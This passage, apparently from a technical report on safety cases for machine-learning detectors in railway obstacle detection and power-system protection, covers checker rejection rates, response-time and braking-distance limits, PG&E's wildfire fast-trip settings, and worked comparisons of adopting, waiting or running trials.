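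A driver who watches the line while the system drives can notice an obstacle the system misses, because the driver has an independent view. But Jackson and colleagues cite research showing that people become less vigilant when they supervise automation. A safety case that relies on the driver therefore needs evidence of how often drivers notice obstacles after long periods with nothing to do.

### The price of a checker

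Checkers reject some correct answers as well as wrong ones. Roßbach and Leuschel measured this for three German shunting signs in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023). Each sign shows two semicircles whose angle indicates whether the train must stop or may pass. A neural network finds the sign, and a checker uses conventional image processing to test the size, similarity and angle of the semicircles. Roßbach and Leuschel tested three versions of the network on 28,283 artificial images containing 43,638 signs.

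| Network | False detections without and with the checker | Correct detections without and with the checker | Share of correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 15% |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 15% |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 10% |

The checker removed nearly all false detections and took only 0.7 milliseconds. But it also removed some correct ones, which reduced the share of signs that the nano network found from 58 to 50 per cent, and it could not recover signs the network had missed. Looser tolerances would keep more correct detections but also let through more false ones.

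What happens after a rejection matters more than the rejection rate. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) put a similar network and checker in control of a simulated train in a shunting yard. In some runs, the train also used a map of signal positions. It then ignored signals detected anywhere else and stopped if it detected none where the map showed one. They ran each arrangement 500 times.

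| Arrangement | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled, in model units |
|---|---|---|
| No map, no checker | 100% | 6 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221 |
| Map only | 82.8% | 248 |
| Map, and checker for all signals | 63.0% | 217 |
| Map, and checker for all except stop signals | 80.4% | 247 |

Without the map or the checker, no runs were dangerous because false stop signals halted the train almost immediately. Adding the checker to the map raised the share of dangerous runs from 17.2 to 37 per cent. In some runs, the train correctly read a signal that allowed it to pass, and the signal then changed to stop. The network recognised the change, but the checker rejected the new reading and the train drove on. When Gruteser and colleagues stopped applying the checker to stop signals, most of the added danger disappeared. A checker should therefore test readings that permit movement,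 and a rejection should never cancel an instruction to stop.

The track-clear demonstration follows this rule, because the system reports zero clear track when the check rejects the model's path. The drawback is needless braking. If the model failed to produce an acceptable path in one image out of ten, a system that processed ten images a second would report zero clear track about once a second. Accuracy for this kind of network is often measured per pixel, so an accuracy of 90 per cent does not necessarily mean that one path in ten fails.

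Engineers could reduce the braking by keeping the last accepted distance and subtracting the distance the train has travelled since. Suppose the checker has confirmed 800 metres of clear track and the train needs 700 metres to stop from 100 km/h. The train can continue for 100 metres, or 3.6 seconds, before it has to brake. This is safe only if nothing enters the track in the meantime, so the hazard analysis has to cover the permitted delay.

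That allowance covers brief failures, but some rejections persist. Jackson and colleagues found that faded or hidden lane markings caused their camera checker to reject correct lanes, and suggested that driverless cars might need better road markings. Snow could cause the same problem on a railway by covering the rails for hours. The checker would correctly withhold confirmation of the track, and trains could not run until a driver or some other method established that the line was clear.

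## Decide how fast the system must act

Checkers, voting and repeated observations of the track all take time, and a safety function that acts too late has failed. Requiring a faster response also reduces the safety margin, because it leaves less time to collect data and a model usually makes more mistakes with less data. Before engineers choose a model or a threshold, the safety case therefore has to state how fast the system must act.

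### Why a fault needs a quick response

In their review of the field, Oelhaf and colleagues give two reasons for disconnecting a faulty line quickly. The fault current puts thermal and mechanical stress on equipment, and a fault that stays connected can lead to failures elsewhere in the network. At a constant current, clearing the fault in half the time halves the heat released in a conductor.

Much of the danger to the wider network comes from generators, which normally turn in step. A short circuit near a power station can stop a generator from delivering its power, but the turbine keeps driving it, so it speeds up. Suppose a 50 Hz generator at full output loses its entire electrical load, and its rotating parts store as much energy as it produces in four seconds. It will be 11 degrees ahead of the other generators after 0.1 seconds, 45 degrees after 0.2 seconds and 101 degrees after 0.3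 seconds. If it gets too far ahead, it can't fall back into step once the fault has gone, and the network loses a power station as well as a line.

### What a shorter window costs

A detector that decides sooner has fewer measurements with which to average out noise. If it averages a signal over 10 milliseconds instead of 20, and the noise varies independently from one sample to the next, the average is about 1.4 times as noisy.

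| Window | Distance from threshold to each value, in standard deviations | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 3.0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 10 ms | 2.1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 ms | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Both kinds of error increase, and moving the threshold can reduce one only by increasing the other. Similarly, the learned detectors described earlier missed far more windows at the start of a fault than after it had developed.

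### Waiting for several positives in a row

A detector can also make each decision quickly but use persistence logic, a rule that sends the trip signal only after several consecutive decisions indicate a fault.

A detector that decides every 2.5 milliseconds makes 400 decisions a second. If errors are independent and each decision has a 10⁻³ chance of causing a false trip, the chance of at least one false trip in a second is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33 per cent. Requiring three positives in a row delays the trip by 5 milliseconds and reduces the chance of a false trip to 10⁻⁹ per decision, which is about one false trip a month.

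However, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive decisions share seven eighths of their data when the window is 20 milliseconds long. A brief disturbance, such as a switching operation, stays in the window for eight decisions and may cause a false positive in all of them. The last column below shows the results if the average rate is still 10⁻³ but all false positives come in runs of eight.

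| Positives required | Added delay | False trips if errors are independent | False trips if errors come in runs of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1,440 an hour | 180 an hour |
| 2 | 2.5 ms | 1.4 an hour | 180 an hour |
| 3 | 5 ms | one a month | 180 an hour |
| 5 | 10 ms | one in 79,000 years | 180 an hour |
| 9 | 20 ms | practically none | none |

Requiring three positives in a row would not prevent the false trips these runs cause. Requiring nine would, but only because every run in the example has the same length, and a longer disturbance would still cause a false trip. Engineers have to measure how long the runs last before they choose how many positives to require. The learned detectors' false trips came in clusters of about two on average, but those tests included no switching operations.

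Persistence also delays the response to weak faults. If a detector flags only half the windows of a high-resistance fault, and its misses are independent, it needs two decisions on average to produce one positive but 14 to produce three in a row. A common compromise is to act at once on a strong signal and wait for confirmation of a weak one. Many conventional overcurrent relays similarly trip sooner when the current is larger.

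### Fast-trip settings against wildfire

California's electricity companies have accepted more false trips in exchange for speed, on a large scale and with conventional protection. A relay on a local distribution line often waits briefly so that a fuse nearer the fault can clear it first, which keeps the outage small. In dry weather, the fault may start a fire during that wait. CPUC's *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, an overview from the state's utility regulator, describes "fast trip" settings that make protective devices more sensitive and shut off the power within a tenth of a second. Customers get no warning of the resulting outages.

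Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) piloted the settings on 18,500 km of line in 2021. They now cover 74,000 km and about two million customers, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). PG&E estimates that ignitions fell by 69 per cent compared with 2018 to 2020, after adjusting for the amount of dangerous fire weather. If the settings caused the whole reduction, they prevent about two ignitions for each one that still happens.

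Fast-trip settings probably don't account for the whole reduction in ignitions. The figure is a before-and-after comparison based on the company's own data, and the monitor's summary gives 65 per cent instead. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) counts 57 reportable ignitions during 2025 in the districts with the highest fire threat, about 58 per cent below the 2019 to 2021 average. It attributes the recent decline mainly to operational measures, which include planned shutoffs in dangerous weather as well as fast-trip settings. The company was also burying lines, insulating conductors and cutting back trees during this period.

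The outages are long because crews normally have to patrol a line before they switch it back on. In 2025, fast-trip outages left affected customers without power for an average of 137 minutes. Filsinger Energy Partners treats lost power as a safety issue in itself because it affects hospitals, emergency communications, and people who depend on medical equipment or electric well pumps. Across PG&E's whole network, average outage time per customer rose from 96 minutes in 2015 to 276 in 2024, then fell to 224 in 2025. Filsinger attributes the rise partly to fast-trip settings, but also to planned shutoffs and to PG&E shifting investment from reliability to wildfire prevention.

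Nobody knows exactly how many of the trips were false. Crews found no cause for 31.9 per cent of them, though a bird or branch that the patrol did not find probably caused some of these. A further 13.7 per cent resulted from the company's own activities, including planned work that unexpectedly tripped a device.

PG&E also uses a function that detects fallen conductors from the electrical pattern of arcing. It tripped 217 times in 2025, and PG&E judged that 45 of these trips probably prevented an ignition. The other 172 were not necessarily false alarms, since a conductor can fall without starting a fire.

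Pressure to restore power quickly also creates a hazard. The monitor reviewed 39 ignition investigations. In five of them, vegetation had touched a line and crews switched it back on with the fault still present. In 2025, PG&E tried a tool that lets crews skip the patrol if updated weather data show that the fire risk has fallen. Crews used it successfully 11 times, and in nine of those cases the outage averaged 21 minutes.

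In 2026, PG&E began a pilot of even faster settings on 1,500 km of line. They cut the time to clear a fault from 150 milliseconds to 67 (from nine cycles of the 60 Hz current to four). This reduces the fault energy by up to 55 per cent, as expected if the current stays constant. As part of its case for the pilot, PG&E reports that the ignition rate in the most dangerous weather was about 4.5 times as high when devices had a delay of more than 60 milliseconds. The size of the effect is uncertain because the finding comes from only 20 ignitions, 11 of which involved the longer delays.

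### Choosing the setting with the least risk

In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Power System Protection Schemes*, Adrianti (2015) proposes choosing between conflicting goals by comparing total risk. For each setting, engineers multiply the likelihood of each type of protection failure by its cost and add up the results. They then choose the setting with the lowest total.

Suppose that, for every 100 faults on a dry line, fast settings would reduce ignitions from three to one but cause 40 more outages than ordinary settings. The fast settings are worthwhile if one ignition does more harm than 20 outages. Ordinary settings could therefore be better on a damp day, when a fire may burn only a patch of grass, and fast settings could be better in extreme fire weather, when a fire could destroy a town.

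The best setting therefore changes with conditions. San Diego Gas & Electric enables its sensitive settings only when it expects extreme fire weather or a planned shutoff. PG&E used to leave about a third of its inland circuits on fast settings for the whole peak season after the first trigger, but in 2025 it began switching the settings on and off as the risk changed. Such a comparison also depends on whose costs are included, and rural customers bear many of the outages.

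Regulators have been slow to collect the data needed for this comparison. Energy Safety (2024), the state office that evaluates wildfire plans, told PG&E to improve its assessment of how the settings affect safety. In the summer of 2026, CPUC's *SED Monthly Performance Report* (2026) still said that formal guidance was limited and that no rule required every utility to report fast-trip outages separately. According to RCRC, an association of rural counties, the regulator has since adopted such a rule for the three large utilities. The proposed text, CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026), requires annual reports from 2027 that state whether the conductor in each outage was bare, covered or insulated, which affects how easily a branch can cause a fault.

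### Braking distance and detection range

For a train, response time translates directly into distance. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the braking rate, then:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

The table assumes a braking rate of 0.7 m/s². Many trains brake more gently, including the one in the earlier track-clear example, which needed 700 metres to stop from 100 km/h.

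| Speed | Braking distance | Added by each second of delay | Total with a 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 90 m | 11 m | 120 m |
| 80 km/h | 350 m | 22 m | 420 m |
| 120 km/h | 790 m | 33 m | 890 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,410 m | 44 m | 1,540 m |
| 200 km/h | 2,200 m | 56 m | 2,370 m |

Engineers can also solve the formula for the highest speed from which a train can stop within a known detection range. The ranges below are those reported earlier for human drivers looking for a small rectangle, plus the farthest distance in the Chengdu tests of learned detectors.

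| Detection range | Source | Highest speed with a 1-second delay | With a 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Drivers at night | 31 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 75 m | Farthest obstacles in Chengdu | 34 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 240 m | Drivers by day, low contrast | 64 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 750 m | Drivers by day, moderate contrast | 114 km/h | 109 km/h |

Trains with human drivers run much faster than this, including at night, because railways rely on fences, level-crossing barriers and the rarity of obstacles rather than on the driver stopping before every small obstacle. The safety case for a driverless train must make clear which standard applies. If the claim is that the train will always stop in time for such an obstacle, it is limited to the speeds in the table. If the claim is that the train is at least as safe as one with a driver, it can run faster, but some collisions will remain and must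 fit within the THR. Detecting an obstacle too late to stop can still reduce the harm. For example, a train at 120 km/h that detects a car 400 metres away and brakes after one second hits it at 88 km/h.

### The 120 km/h limit and newer sensors

Peleska and colleagues limited the Bremen design to 120 km/h because of a lack of failure data for faster trains, not because of a braking calculation. At the braking rate used here, a train travelling at 120 km/h with a three-second delay has to detect obstacles 890 metres away. The 4 per cent miss probability per channel in the group's calculation would have to hold at that distance, so a measurement at 100 metres would not be enough to support it.

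To raise the limit with a longer-range sensor, engineers would also need to know its miss rates at the longer distance, in each kind of weather and light, and the joint miss rates of all channels. For 200 km/h, that distance is almost 2.4 km. At that range, the camera in the track-clear example, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, would show a person half a metre wide as less than half a pixel wide. A lens with ten times the focal length would show the person as about four pixels wide but would cover a much narrower view. A LiDAR sensor with rows 0.1 degrees apart would leave vertical gaps of about 4 metres.

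On a curve, the sensor's view may be blocked before it reaches its full range. If a cutting leaves 10 metres of clear space on the inside of a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the longest straight view along the track is √(8 × 1,000 × 10), or about 280 metres. With a three-second delay, a train can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h at most, however good its camera is. A faster train would need information from elsewhere, such as a radar beside the track.

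### Braking before the detector is certain

Requiring a detection to persist delays a train's response relatively little if it uses only a few images. At ten images a second, waiting for five detections in a row adds 0.4 seconds, during which a train at 120 km/h travels 13 metres. As with the relay, this removes brief errors but not a shadow that looks like an obstacle for several seconds.

A train can also start braking after the first positive image, before the detection is confirmed, and release the brakes if later images show that the track is clear. At 0.7 m/s², one second of unnecessary braking reduces the speed by only 2.5 km/h. Peleska and colleagues use a reversible response of this kind, in which the train slows for an obstacle and returns to normal speed once the obstacle has gone. A relay can't respond this way because a circuit breaker is either open or closed.

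### Writing the limits into the safety case

The results go into the safety case as a permitted speed, a limit on delay, and a degraded mode for conditions that shorten the detector's range.

The permitted speed should depend on a range at which the detector meets its error budget, not on the distance at which it typically first detects something. If a detector met its error budget at the drivers' detection ranges, engineers could subtract 10 per cent from those ranges as a margin, allow three seconds of delay and round the resulting speeds down to the nearest 5 km/h. The train could then run at 100 km/h in good daylight, 55 km/h in low contrast and 20 km/h at night. On a curve, a shorter view might require a lower speed. Conventional train protection can enforce all these limits.

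The delay limit must cover the time from light reaching the camera to full braking. A three-second limit might allow 0.1 seconds to take and transfer the image, 0.3 for the model and checker, 0.4 for confirmation, 2.0 for the brakes to build up force and 0.2 in reserve. Meeting the limit on average is not enough, because one slow answer at the wrong moment could lead to a collision. A simple conventional timer should apply the brakes if no answer arrives in time, and tests should count a late answer as a miss.

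A utility can write a similar limit for a relay. Suppose a learned detector has to meet the 67-millisecond target of PG&E's pilot, and the breaker needs 50 milliseconds to interrupt the current. That leaves 17 milliseconds for everything else. Waiting for five positives in a row would take 10 milliseconds, but waiting for nine would take 20 and exceed the limit. If longer runs of false positives are a problem, the utility needs another remedy, such as requiring agreement with a conventional element. If the detector's output is late or its data are incomplete, the conventional relay alone should determine whether the breaker trips.

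The degraded mode needs a trigger that does not depend on the model, such as a visibility sensor, and the safety case has to cover the time the change takes. If a train running at 100 km/h enters a fog bank that reduces its limit to 55 km/h, it needs 18 seconds and about 380 metres to slow down, and during that time it is travelling too fast for its detection range. If this happened once a day, and the chance of meeting an obstacle during the change were one in a million, the hazard rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about 40 per cent of the freight train's THR. To reduce this share, the railway could measure visibility along the line and slow trains before they reach the fog.

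## Weigh deadlines against the risk of not adopting AI

A railway or utility that postpones a machine-learning detector will continue to have the accidents and outages that its present equipment doesn't prevent. But if it has to install the detector by a fixed date, it may stop testing before a rare cluster of failures appears. A safety case that examines only the new system leaves out the risk of keeping the present equipment.

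### Harm from the present systems

The most detailed official figures come from power protection. A misoperation occurs when a protection system trips needlessly, trips too slowly or fails to trip. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by all protection operations, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains. WECC, the regional body for the west of the continent, counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3 per cent, in the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 per cent for the central region in 2024.

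Misoperations often accompany larger disturbances. NERC found them in 34 of 60 transmission-related events in 2024, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* reports that misoperations have historically made most cascading blackouts worse, and that needless trips are by far the most common kind of misoperation.

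A learned fault detector could prevent only some of these misoperations. Incorrect settings are among the leading causes, and a better detector wouldn't correct a wrong line length in a protection study. A program that checks settings before engineers install them might prevent more misoperations with less risk, because it never sends a trip signal. The existing systems are also improving without AI. The central region's misoperation rate in 2024 was its lowest in six years. Nationally, misoperations played a part in 46 of 70 events in 2023, and NERC thinks that task forces, workshops and analysis probably explain the drop to 34 in 2024.

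Changes in the grid could reverse that progress. As inverters replace generators, fault currents fall, so relays triggered by large currents become more likely to miss faults. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, reports that demand from data centres can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, too fast for existing protection systems or human operators to handle. The laboratory is testing AI tools for control rooms with Amazon Web Services, which supplies the tools and also runs data centres. NERC's more measured assessment for 2025, summarised by the American Public Power Association (2026), found that the grid performed reliably but that new risks are reducing the margin for error.

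Eurostat counted more than 800 deaths in EU railway accidents in 2023, excluding suicides, and most of the victims were trespassers or people on level crossings. A better obstacle detector could save only a fraction of these people, because many step or drive onto the track when the train is already too close to stop. Train drivers also make mistakes, such as passing a red signal, but where conventional train protection is installed, it prevents most of the collisions that these mistakes would cause.

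A union safety official interviewed by Hunter and colleagues pointed out that closing a railway can also cause harm, because some passengers drive instead and driving is more dangerous. If car travel is 20 times as dangerous per kilometre and 30 per cent of passengers switch to it while the rest stay at home, the closure causes six times the harm that normal train service would have caused. A detector that stops all traffic whenever snow hides the rails could therefore increase total harm even if it never misses an obstacle.

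Serious reactor accidents are so rare that nuclear operators have no comparable annual count. Most of the remaining harm comes from old waste. The US Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* puts the department's cleanup liability at $540 billion over eight decades. The cleanup includes about 90 million gallons (340,000 cubic metres) of highly radioactive waste in tanks. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which advises the British nuclear regulator, ONR, expects large safety benefits from autonomous vehicles that clean up old sites and from software that warns operators when safety systems are under stress. It also notes that methods for validating such systems are still being developed.

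### Evidence that a deadline removes

The National Academies explain why the missing evidence tends to concern rare conditions. Training reduces a model's total error, so the model can gain accuracy in common situations while losing accuracy in uncommon ones. Some hazards also become apparent only when a system operates in the real world.

Suppose a railway runs disconnected detectors on 50 trains with two demands a day each, which gives 36,500 demands in a year. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 demands, like the low-sun example earlier, has a 2.6 per cent chance of never appearing during the year. If a deadline cuts the trial to three months, that chance rises to 40 per cent. The cut affects the estimate of average performance much less. For a detector that misses 4 per cent of obstacles, the uncertainty in that rate grows only from about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. A manager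 who looks only at the average would see almost no loss from finishing nine months early.

The season matters too, because a summer trial doesn't include low winter sun. Late projects make the problem worse because they tend to rush their final stages. In AMLAS, these are independent verification and tests on the installed system, the stages most likely to expose a mistake by the developers.

The spread of inverters is a reason to replace old relays, but it also weakens the evidence for a new model. The National Academies warn that error rates rise when cases that were rare in training become common. A fault detector trained on data from last year's network may therefore be exposed to the same unfamiliar currents as the relay it replaces.

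Haste may also lead a railway to adopt a function before the technology can perform it. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), from the same York group as the interviews, describes a small, informal test of signal detection. British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before they pass it, which at 125 mph means seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. The researchers photographed green signals from 400 metres with high-resolution cameras. A detector based on OSDaR23, a public set of railway images, made no valid detections. This was only one test, and the data was intended mainly for other tasks, but reading signals is a basic part of a driver's job.

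Most staff in the York interviews did not want to replace drivers, but they welcomed aids that help drivers read signs and signals. Such an aid could bring some of the benefit early, because a driver who stays vigilant may still notice a signal the aid misses.

### Acceptance rules and uncertain benefits

In a hypothetical case, the current system causes one serious event a year. Engineers are 90 per cent sure that its replacement would cause 0.6 a year, but they see a 10 per cent chance that an undiscovered cluster of failures would raise the rate to 5. The replacement's expected rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.04 events a year, slightly higher than the current rate.

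Whether the new system is acceptable depends on the rule that the assessor applies.

**A new system must be no worse than the existing one** under the rule French railways call GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The new system passes if the assessor uses the most likely rate, 0.6, and narrowly fails on the expected rate, 1.04. If the chance of the hidden failure were 8 per cent, the expected rate would be 0.95 and the system would pass. An assessor who wanted 95 per cent confidence that the new system is no worse would reject it at either probability. The safety case therefore has to state which quantity it compares. "Globally" means that an improvement in one hazard can compensate for a deterioration in another.

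European railway law lets an applicant argue that a system is safe by comparing it with a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use. The two must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar conditions. A new interlocking usually has such a predecessor, but a learned obstacle detector does not. A human driver is a poor substitute because drivers also listen, remember the route and talk to signallers. The driver measurements by Tagiew and Balaji could supply a reference only for detection distance. Without a suitable reference, the applicant has to estimate the risk explicitly, which brings back the 10 per cent. The comparison rule gives no credit for any expected benefit beyond equal safety.

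British law requires organisations to reduce risks to a level that is **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)**. They must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Because ALARP compares measures, an uncertain benefit counts in proportion to its probability. If a serious event does £20 million of harm, a system known to cause 0.6 events a year would prevent £8 million of harm a year, and an operator would need a good reason not to buy it. But with the 10 per cent chance of failure included, the new system adds £0.8 million of expected harm a year. The operator should then ask what it would cost to find out whether the new system is one that would fail.

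The first two rules prevent a change for the worse, but they don't require anyone to justify keeping the old system. ALARP does, although an operator can still make the wrong decision under it. In the mid-1990s, Britain decided against fitting automatic train protection across its whole network because the cost per life saved was too high. In 1999, a driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London, and the collision killed 31 people. Automatic train protection would have prevented it. By the end of 2003, Britain had fitted a cheaper conventional system that brakes trains at red signals. Better conventional equipment may also be an alternative to a learned model, so engineers should include it in the comparison.

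### Adopt, wait or run a trial

Over two years, the operator in the example could adopt the new system at once, keep the old one, or try the new one on 5 per cent of the network for a year and then adopt it everywhere unless the trial revealed a problem.

During the trial year, the expected number of events is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.04 = 1.002. If the trial always detects a bad system, the operator goes back to the old system whenever the new one is bad, so the expected number in the second year is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. The two-year total is about 1.64.

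The result is much less favourable if the operator looks only for accidents. A bad system would cause an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 accidents in the trial area, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 per cent. In the other 78 per cent of cases, the operator installs the bad system everywhere.

| Policy | Expected events in two years |
|---|---|
| Adopt at once and keep the system | 2.08 |
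| Wait | 2.00 |
| Trial in which only accidents count | 1.95 |
| Adopt at once, but withdraw after a year with three or more events | 1.74 |
| Trial that always reveals a bad system | 1.64 |

The third figure leaves out the 3 per cent chance that a good system causes an accident during the trial, which would lead the operator to reject it. Including that chance raises the total to 1.96.

If each event costs £20 million, the trial that always works is worth £7.2 million more than waiting, and the one that counts only accidents is worth about £0.9 million more. The difference of more than £6 million comes from better measurement, so the operator can use it to judge how much to spend on measurement.

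The example simplifies in several ways that affect the ranking:

- **The probability of a bad system is a guess.** Adopting at once beats waiting if the probability is below 9.1 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an undiscovered failure that precisely.
- **The old system's rate stays constant.** If changes in the grid raised it to 1.2 in the second year, waiting would cost 2.2 events and adopting at once would be better. If conventional improvements lowered it to 0.8, waiting would cost 1.8.
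- **The first policy allows no withdrawal.** An operator that can remove the system after a bad year does much better, as the fourth row shows, because full adoption provides 20 times as much evidence as the trial. But if the system is bad, the operator learns this from about five serious events. Withdrawal also has to be practical, which it may not be if the railway has scrapped the old equipment or no longer employs enough drivers.
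- **All events are equally serious and independent.** One event that disables a whole network could outweigh many local ones.
- **The trial area is typical.** It is assumed to have 5 per cent of the events that the whole network would have.

### What the trial has to measure

A trial should count missed demands, because most misses don't lead to an accident. Suppose one miss in a hundred leads to a serious event, since the obstacle is usually small or moves away in time. In the trial area, a good system would produce about 3 misses a year and a bad one about 25. If the operator agrees in advance to stop the trial at ten misses, it will catch a bad system more than 99.9 per cent of the time and reject a good one about 0.1 per cent of the time. This rule brings the expected total back to 1.64.

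To count the obstacles or faults the model misses, the operator needs a record of them that doesn't come from the model. On a railway, this record could combine drivers' reports, track inspections and staged obstacles. In power protection, engineers can compare the model's decisions with relay recordings from both ends of the line.

The detectors can also run disconnected during the trial. The first year then has 1.0 event, the same as with waiting, and the operator can collect data from the entire network instead of 5 per cent of it. A disconnected trial can't show how staff will react to the system or whether the brakes respond correctly, so a small connected trial should follow.

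The choice of locations can matter more than their number. Suppose the extra failures all happen at ten tunnel mouths. If the operator picks 5 per cent of the network at random, the trial has a 60 per cent chance of including none of the ten. The operator should therefore use the groups described earlier, such as curves, level crossings and weak fault currents, to choose where the trial takes place. Engineers should also record every needless stop or trip, and whether several units fail at the same moment.

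A shorter trial is better if it still provides this information. With a six-month trial that always detects a bad system, the total over two years falls to 1.46 events, because a good system enters service sooner. But if a bad system fails only in winter and the trial runs in summer, the trial won't detect it. The next 18 months contain two winters, and the total is about 2.3. That is worse than adopting at once, because the trial delays a good system without keeping out a bad one. A deadline is therefore reasonable when the safety case lists the conditions that the trial has to cover and shows that it will cover them in time.

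### The RAND argument for early adoption

The best-known argument against waiting comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Kalra and Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared two policies for automated vehicles. One allows them on the road when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other keeps them off the road until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

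This result has two causes. Human drivers cause so much harm that even a small improvement saves many lives. About 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so cutting deaths by 10 per cent across all traffic would save 3,700 lives a year. Early use also gives developers more experience, which helps them make the vehicles safer sooner.

The argument assumes that somebody has established the 10 per cent figure. In the invented example, the new system is probably 40 per cent safer, but its expected harm is higher because there is a small chance that it is much worse. On roads, a large fleet would reveal such a mistake fairly quickly, because fatal crashes are common enough to count.

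Learning this way is harder when a system is already very safe. A fleet of 50 freight trains that exactly met the THR of 10⁻⁷ would produce one hazard every 23 years on average. If the detector were ten times worse, the average would be one every 2.3 years, and there would still be a 42 per cent chance of two years without a hazard. The operator might take those two years as proof of success. Each retraining also weakens the earlier evidence, so a railway cannot improve its detector every few weeks as a car company might.

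Average harm is not a sufficient measure when systems can fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 relays has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false trip in a major storm. If they fail independently, one relay trips per storm on average, and more than five rarely do. If they all run the same model and share its mistakes completely, none trips falsely in 999 storms out of 1,000, and all 1,000 trip in the remaining one. The average is the same, but engineers design transmission networks to survive the loss of any single large component, so the network would withstand most of the independent trips and collapse in the shared failure. Kalra and Groves compared total deaths, which is reasonable if crashes happen one at a time. For a protection scheme, the comparison should also include the size of the worst event.

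The RAND argument applies best to functions where harm is already frequent, a failure stays local and the operator can withdraw the system quickly. An alarm for fallen conductors on rural lines might qualify, since ordinary relays often miss such faults and a false alarm sends out a crew instead of disconnecting customers. The argument is weaker for an obstacle detector on a driverless main line, because the detector would replace a person whom the railway could not easily bring back.

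### The Genesis Mission

The US government is pressing for speed through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy AI programme. A November 2025 executive order launched it to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first year's awards covered 297 projects by October 2026.

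The Department of Energy aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster in planning, connecting new users, operations and security. It is less clear about the benefit to customers. It promises an improvement of "at least 10%" in cost and reliability on its challenge page, *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy*, but "up to 10 percent" in its press release, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026).

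Much of the work on AI for the grid helps planners and operators rather than controlling circuit breakers directly. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a model that should simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours to help planners connect new loads. *From Vision to Reality*, also from Brookhaven, reports that researchers validated a related model on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's network. Argonne National Laboratory is developing GridMind, an assistant that explains its recommendations to operators and leaves the decision to them.

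The Department of Energy's call for applications contains several requirements that would help a safety case. Projects on grid modelling should include a rigorous statistical description of uncertainty, and a separate group of projects studies uncertainty itself. Projects on modelling and on operations need a partner from the electricity industry that can provide real data, and must devote at least 20 per cent of their effort to a demonstration. Tools that recommend control actions in real time should be transparent enough for operators to understand and validate the recommendations.

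But the grid topic does not require a safety case, a limit on any hazard or results for the worst conditions, and it does not mention protective relays. Those omissions are understandable in a research programme whose tools mostly give advice, but they become important if a utility later treats a successful demonstration as evidence that automatic control is safe. The department lists the industry's "low risk tolerance" among the obstacles, although utilities are cautious partly because they are responsible for the blackouts and fires that a bad decision can cause. The department also says in its call that technology suppliers may lack realistic places to test their systems. The national laboratories could help solve that problem without anyone having to accept more risk.

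The speed target could weaken the human check. Suppose a grid study takes nine hours to calculate and one hour to review. If AI makes the calculation 100 times faster, the whole decision takes about 65 minutes, only nine times faster than before. To reach even the lower target of 20 times, the engineer would have to finish the review in about 25 minutes, and to reach 100 times, in about 36 seconds. A utility that adopts the target should apply it to the calculation and set the review time separately.

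The schedule for early projects is short as well. First-phase teams face a review after six months, with a possible three-month extension, and their projects end after nine months if they don't advance. PNNL (2026) describes the review criteria as faster discovery, better prediction, improved experiments and new insights. Six months is long enough to judge a research idea, but not to test a relay model on naturally occurring faults. At the Chinese fault rate used earlier, it would take about 680,000 km of line to collect, in six months, the 1,100 faults needed to support the missed-trip limit.

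In nuclear power, the department wants to develop reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, while keeping people involved in the work. The largest award in the July 2026 round, $60 million over three years, went to a project with these aims at Idaho National Laboratory, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

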